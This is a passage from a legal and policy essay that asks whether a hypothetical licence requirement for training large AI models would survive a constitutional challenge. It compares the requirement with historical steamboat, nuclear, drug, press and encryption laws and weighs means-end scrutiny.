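| Encryption export controls | Exporters of strong encryption needed a licence | To protect intelligence gathering | 1990s | People could write and use encryption freely at home |

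The steamboat laws have the best dates because they fall between the ratification of the Bill of Rights and the Fourteenth Amendment. The 1838 act was weak because owners paid the inspectors for each inspection and the act didn't specify how to test a boiler. Ten years later, the US patent commissioner estimated that steamboat explosions had killed 2,563 people since 1816. In 1852 Congress required pressure tests on passenger steamers and licences for their engineers and pilots.

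A challenger would answer that Congress never required anyone to get permission to build a steamboat. Congress waited more than two decades after the first deadly explosions to act, and then chose inspection. Under the history test, if earlier lawmakers addressed a similar danger differently, that counts against the modern law.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the closest match in how it regulates, because it required a company to get a permit before building a reactor. Congress also acted early, passing the 1946 act within a year of Hiroshima and before any commercial reactor existed. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the bill's penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. But bomb-grade uranium is scarce and has few ordinary uses, while the chips that train a dangerous model can also train a harmless one. The bomb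 had also killed tens of thousands of people before Congress acted.

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object in time. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries, Congress required the agency's approval and put the burden of proof on the company. The rules on human trials may be a better analogue than the rules on sales. A company must send the FDA its plans before it gives an experimental drug to people, and can usually start after 30 days unless the agency objects. The trial rules support the statute if a training run is like a human trial, but not if it is like the laboratory work that comes before one.

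English press licensing counts against the statute. Under the Licensing Act of 1662, officials read books before publication. The act also aimed to cut the number of master printers to 20, a limit on the means of production somewhat like a cap on computing power. Parliament let it lapse in 1695. Blackstone later wrote that liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications," and American lawyers knew his work well when the states ratified the First Amendment. The government's best answer is that the licensers looked for forbidden opinions, while the AI agency would look for an ability to cause mass death.

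Like the statute, the encryption controls relied on a technical threshold. In the early 1990s, exporters could usually get permission to sell products with 40-bit keys, but not with much stronger ones. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours using about 250 networked computers. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations could also become outdated, as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. Congress could let the agency adjust it, and Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported that the Sanders and Casar bill would do this. But courts in free-speech cases distrust licensing schemes that leave officials much discretion, so letting the agency adjust the threshold could expose the statute to a free-speech challenge.

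### Three levels of generality

The government would start with the broad principle that it may require approval before people do things that could kill many others. This principle is too broad for a First Amendment case because it would also justify licensing books. The steamboat, reactor and drug laws all fit it, as do the founding-era limits on storing gunpowder, so the statute would stand. But press licensing fits it too, because the English government after the Civil War believed that seditious printing had helped to cause the war, which killed a large share of the population.

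A narrower principle is that the government may require experts to inspect a dangerous product before it puts the public at risk. The steamboat and drug laws still fit this principle, which supports a licence to release a model. It supports a licence to train one only if training itself puts the public at risk. The government could argue that it does, because a thief could steal a finished model before its release, or the developer could lose control of it during internal use. If a judge rejected that argument, the government would have to rely on the Atomic Energy Act, the only one of the five laws that required approval before construction. That Act dates from the twentieth century, and courts applying the history test have treated laws from that period as supporting evidence at most.

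The challenger would prefer to ask whether governments have traditionally required approval before someone creates software. If the court asked that question, it would strike down the statute, because none of the five laws required such approval. The encryption rules came closest, but they required a licence only for exports. The challenger could add that programmers worked for some 70 years without needing a licence, even though software could already do serious damage. When Congress addressed computer crime in 1986, it punished people who broke into computers but did not require programmers to get a licence.

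All three versions use the same facts about AI and the same five old laws. The middle description is the most defensible because it preserves a concern of the legislators of 1838 and 1962, that passengers and patients could not check the danger for themselves. It also avoids endorsing press licensing. But the old statutes don't require a judge to choose it, and a court would still need present-day evidence to decide the hardest question, whether training alone is dangerous.

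### Whether AI is unprecedented

If a judge considers AI unprecedented, *Bruen*'s nuanced approach may allow a looser comparison, and the lack of historical laws on creating software would matter less. The best-known case against treating AI as exceptional is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but took decades to do so, as people and organizations learned to use them. They expect people to remain in control of AI and doubt that a sudden leap in its abilities would quickly transform the world.

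Much of the evidence on the other side concerns speed. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading developers' code. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in what models can do from their slower adoption, so faster progress alone does not refute them, but the rapid adoption of AI for programming fits their account less well.

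This debate would not settle the legal question, because a technology can be "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still be a dramatic technological change, as electricity was. A judge could accept their whole account of the pace of social change and still find that no earlier lawmaker had a chance to regulate a machine that can do expert cryptanalysis for a non-expert. The D.C. Circuit would then accept a looser historical analogy, because it treats a dramatic technological change as enough. The Third Circuit might refuse, describing the misuse of tools to hurt others as an old problem.

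Whether even AI that improves AI counts as new depends on how it is described. Engineers have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and computers to design better computers. But people still did most of the thinking at each step, which limited the pace. If AI systems take over that work, the strongest argument for novelty is that people no longer limit the pace. A judge would have to decide whether this is a difference in speed or in kind, and the case law offers no test for that.

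Political incentives complicate the evidence on whether AI is unprecedented. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, supports principles that advise against new regulators for AI. He said that policymakers "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-a-kind policy problem," according to Forkast. Sanders, who wants a new department, calls AI an existential threat to humanity. Calling AI unprecedented helps those who want a legislature to pass new rules, but someone challenging the resulting law in court could quote its sponsors as evidence that no old law is a good match.

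### How analogies steer policy

Comparisons with older technologies influence a law well before anyone challenges it. In his 2023 review, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors and Why They Matter for Policy*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a black box, a tool, a weapon and a strategic asset. He grouped them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it does in society, or what effects it has. Maas argues that such analogies affect which problems researchers study, which ones reach the political agenda, and how legislators and judges respond.

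The five laws in the table would lead to very different agencies. Lawmakers who think of a training run as a reactor will want a permit before work starts, guards at the site and secrecy about the design. If they think of drugs, they will want trials in stages, with the burden of proof on the developer. The steamboat comparison suggests technical standards and travelling inspectors, and the printing press comparison suggests no agency at all.

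Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compared AI companies with the average food truck. Because food trucks need permits and inspections, the comparison makes a licence for an AI company seem like the least a government could ask. But health inspectors know what a safe kitchen looks like, and nobody has an equally reliable checklist for a model that does not exist yet.

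Maas thinks policymakers need analogies but warns against using them without reflection. One safeguard is to work through several analogies and write down where each one fails, as in the last column of the table. This would improve the design of a statute but would help less in court under the history test, because each side will emphasize the mismatches that suit its client.

### The statute under means-end scrutiny

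A judge applying means-end scrutiny would first have to choose the standard. If training is conduct with no expressive element, the statute needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim and would almost certainly stand. If the statute is a content-neutral limit on a tool for making speech, it faces intermediate scrutiny. If the agency could refuse approval because of the opinions or ideas a model might express, a judge would probably apply strict scrutiny. The hypothetical statute is aimed at deaths and damage, which favours intermediate scrutiny, but a model's instructions for making a weapon are words, so a judge could also see the statute as restricting speech for its content.

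The approval requirement raises a separate problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to decide quickly and go to court itself to defend a refusal. The hypothetical statute would fail that rule because it leaves the developer to appeal. In 2002 the Court did not require those safeguards for content-neutral permits for events in a Chicago park, but it still looked for clear standards and access to a court. Congress could avoid the dispute by requiring the agency to sue whenever it wants to stop a training run.

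Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would need evidence on six points:

- Models near the threshold can cause serious harm. The best evidence would come from controlled trials in which non-experts attempt steps of a dangerous task with and without a model's help.
- Some of that danger arises before release, through theft, internal use or loss of control.
- The threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones reasonably well.
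- The agency can judge the risk from a training plan.
- Milder rules would leave much of the danger in place.
- The delay and expense do not prevent much more research than necessary.

Courts may defer to Congress's predictions on several of these points, especially if national security is involved. The fourth point is the hardest to prove. Developers can forecast fairly well how much a larger training run will improve a model's average accuracy at predicting text, but not which abilities will appear. An official reading the training plan for the model that attacked HAWK, for example, might not have guessed that it would find a new flaw in a digital signature scheme. If the agency can't tell dangerous plans from safe ones, its refusals will be guesses, and a judge could reasonably conclude that the licence does little to advance its purpose.

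The availability of milder rules also makes licensing harder for the government to defend. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government need not choose the least restrictive option, but in 2014 the Supreme Court struck down protest-free zones around abortion clinics in Massachusetts partly because the state had not seriously tried gentler measures. Congress has several alternatives to consider. A House discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office provides for voluntary federal guidelines and defines independent organizations that could verify a developer's work. Senate negotiators have discussed a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The European Union requires developers to notify regulators of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but does not make them wait for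 approval.

Narayanan and Kapoor's work would also help the challenger. They argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email filters, for example, catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them, and better software security protects against every attacker. They also warn that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure. The government could reply that no filter can stop an engineered virus once it is spreading. That reply is good for biological weapons but weaker for fraud, so a statute limited to the gravest dangers would be easier to defend.

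The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would be harder to defend on this point than the hypothetical statute. As Reason points out, the bill forbids developing, possessing or funding any system with even one trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, including the capacity to automate AI research, which its sponsors say today's models already have. If they are right, the bill would outlaw models that people already use, without proof that each one is dangerous. Amodei's proposal is easier to defend because the government would block only training it considers risky, though it would still have to explain how it knows the training is risky.

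The downside of delay is easier to measure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic already follows a voluntary 14-day version of Amodei's proposed wait before a new model helps build its successor. Records of these waits could show how much research they delay, though a company that supports the idea may not be typical.

A drafter could also reduce the forecasting problem by borrowing from drug trials. The statute could let training begin without approval but require the developer to stop at set points, test the partly trained model and show the results to the agency before continuing. Officials would judge a model they could examine, and a developer whose model passed would lose days instead of months. In a free-speech case, the government would have to show that testing a partly trained model reveals dangers early enough to stop them, but it would not have to prove that a training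 run is like a drug trial.
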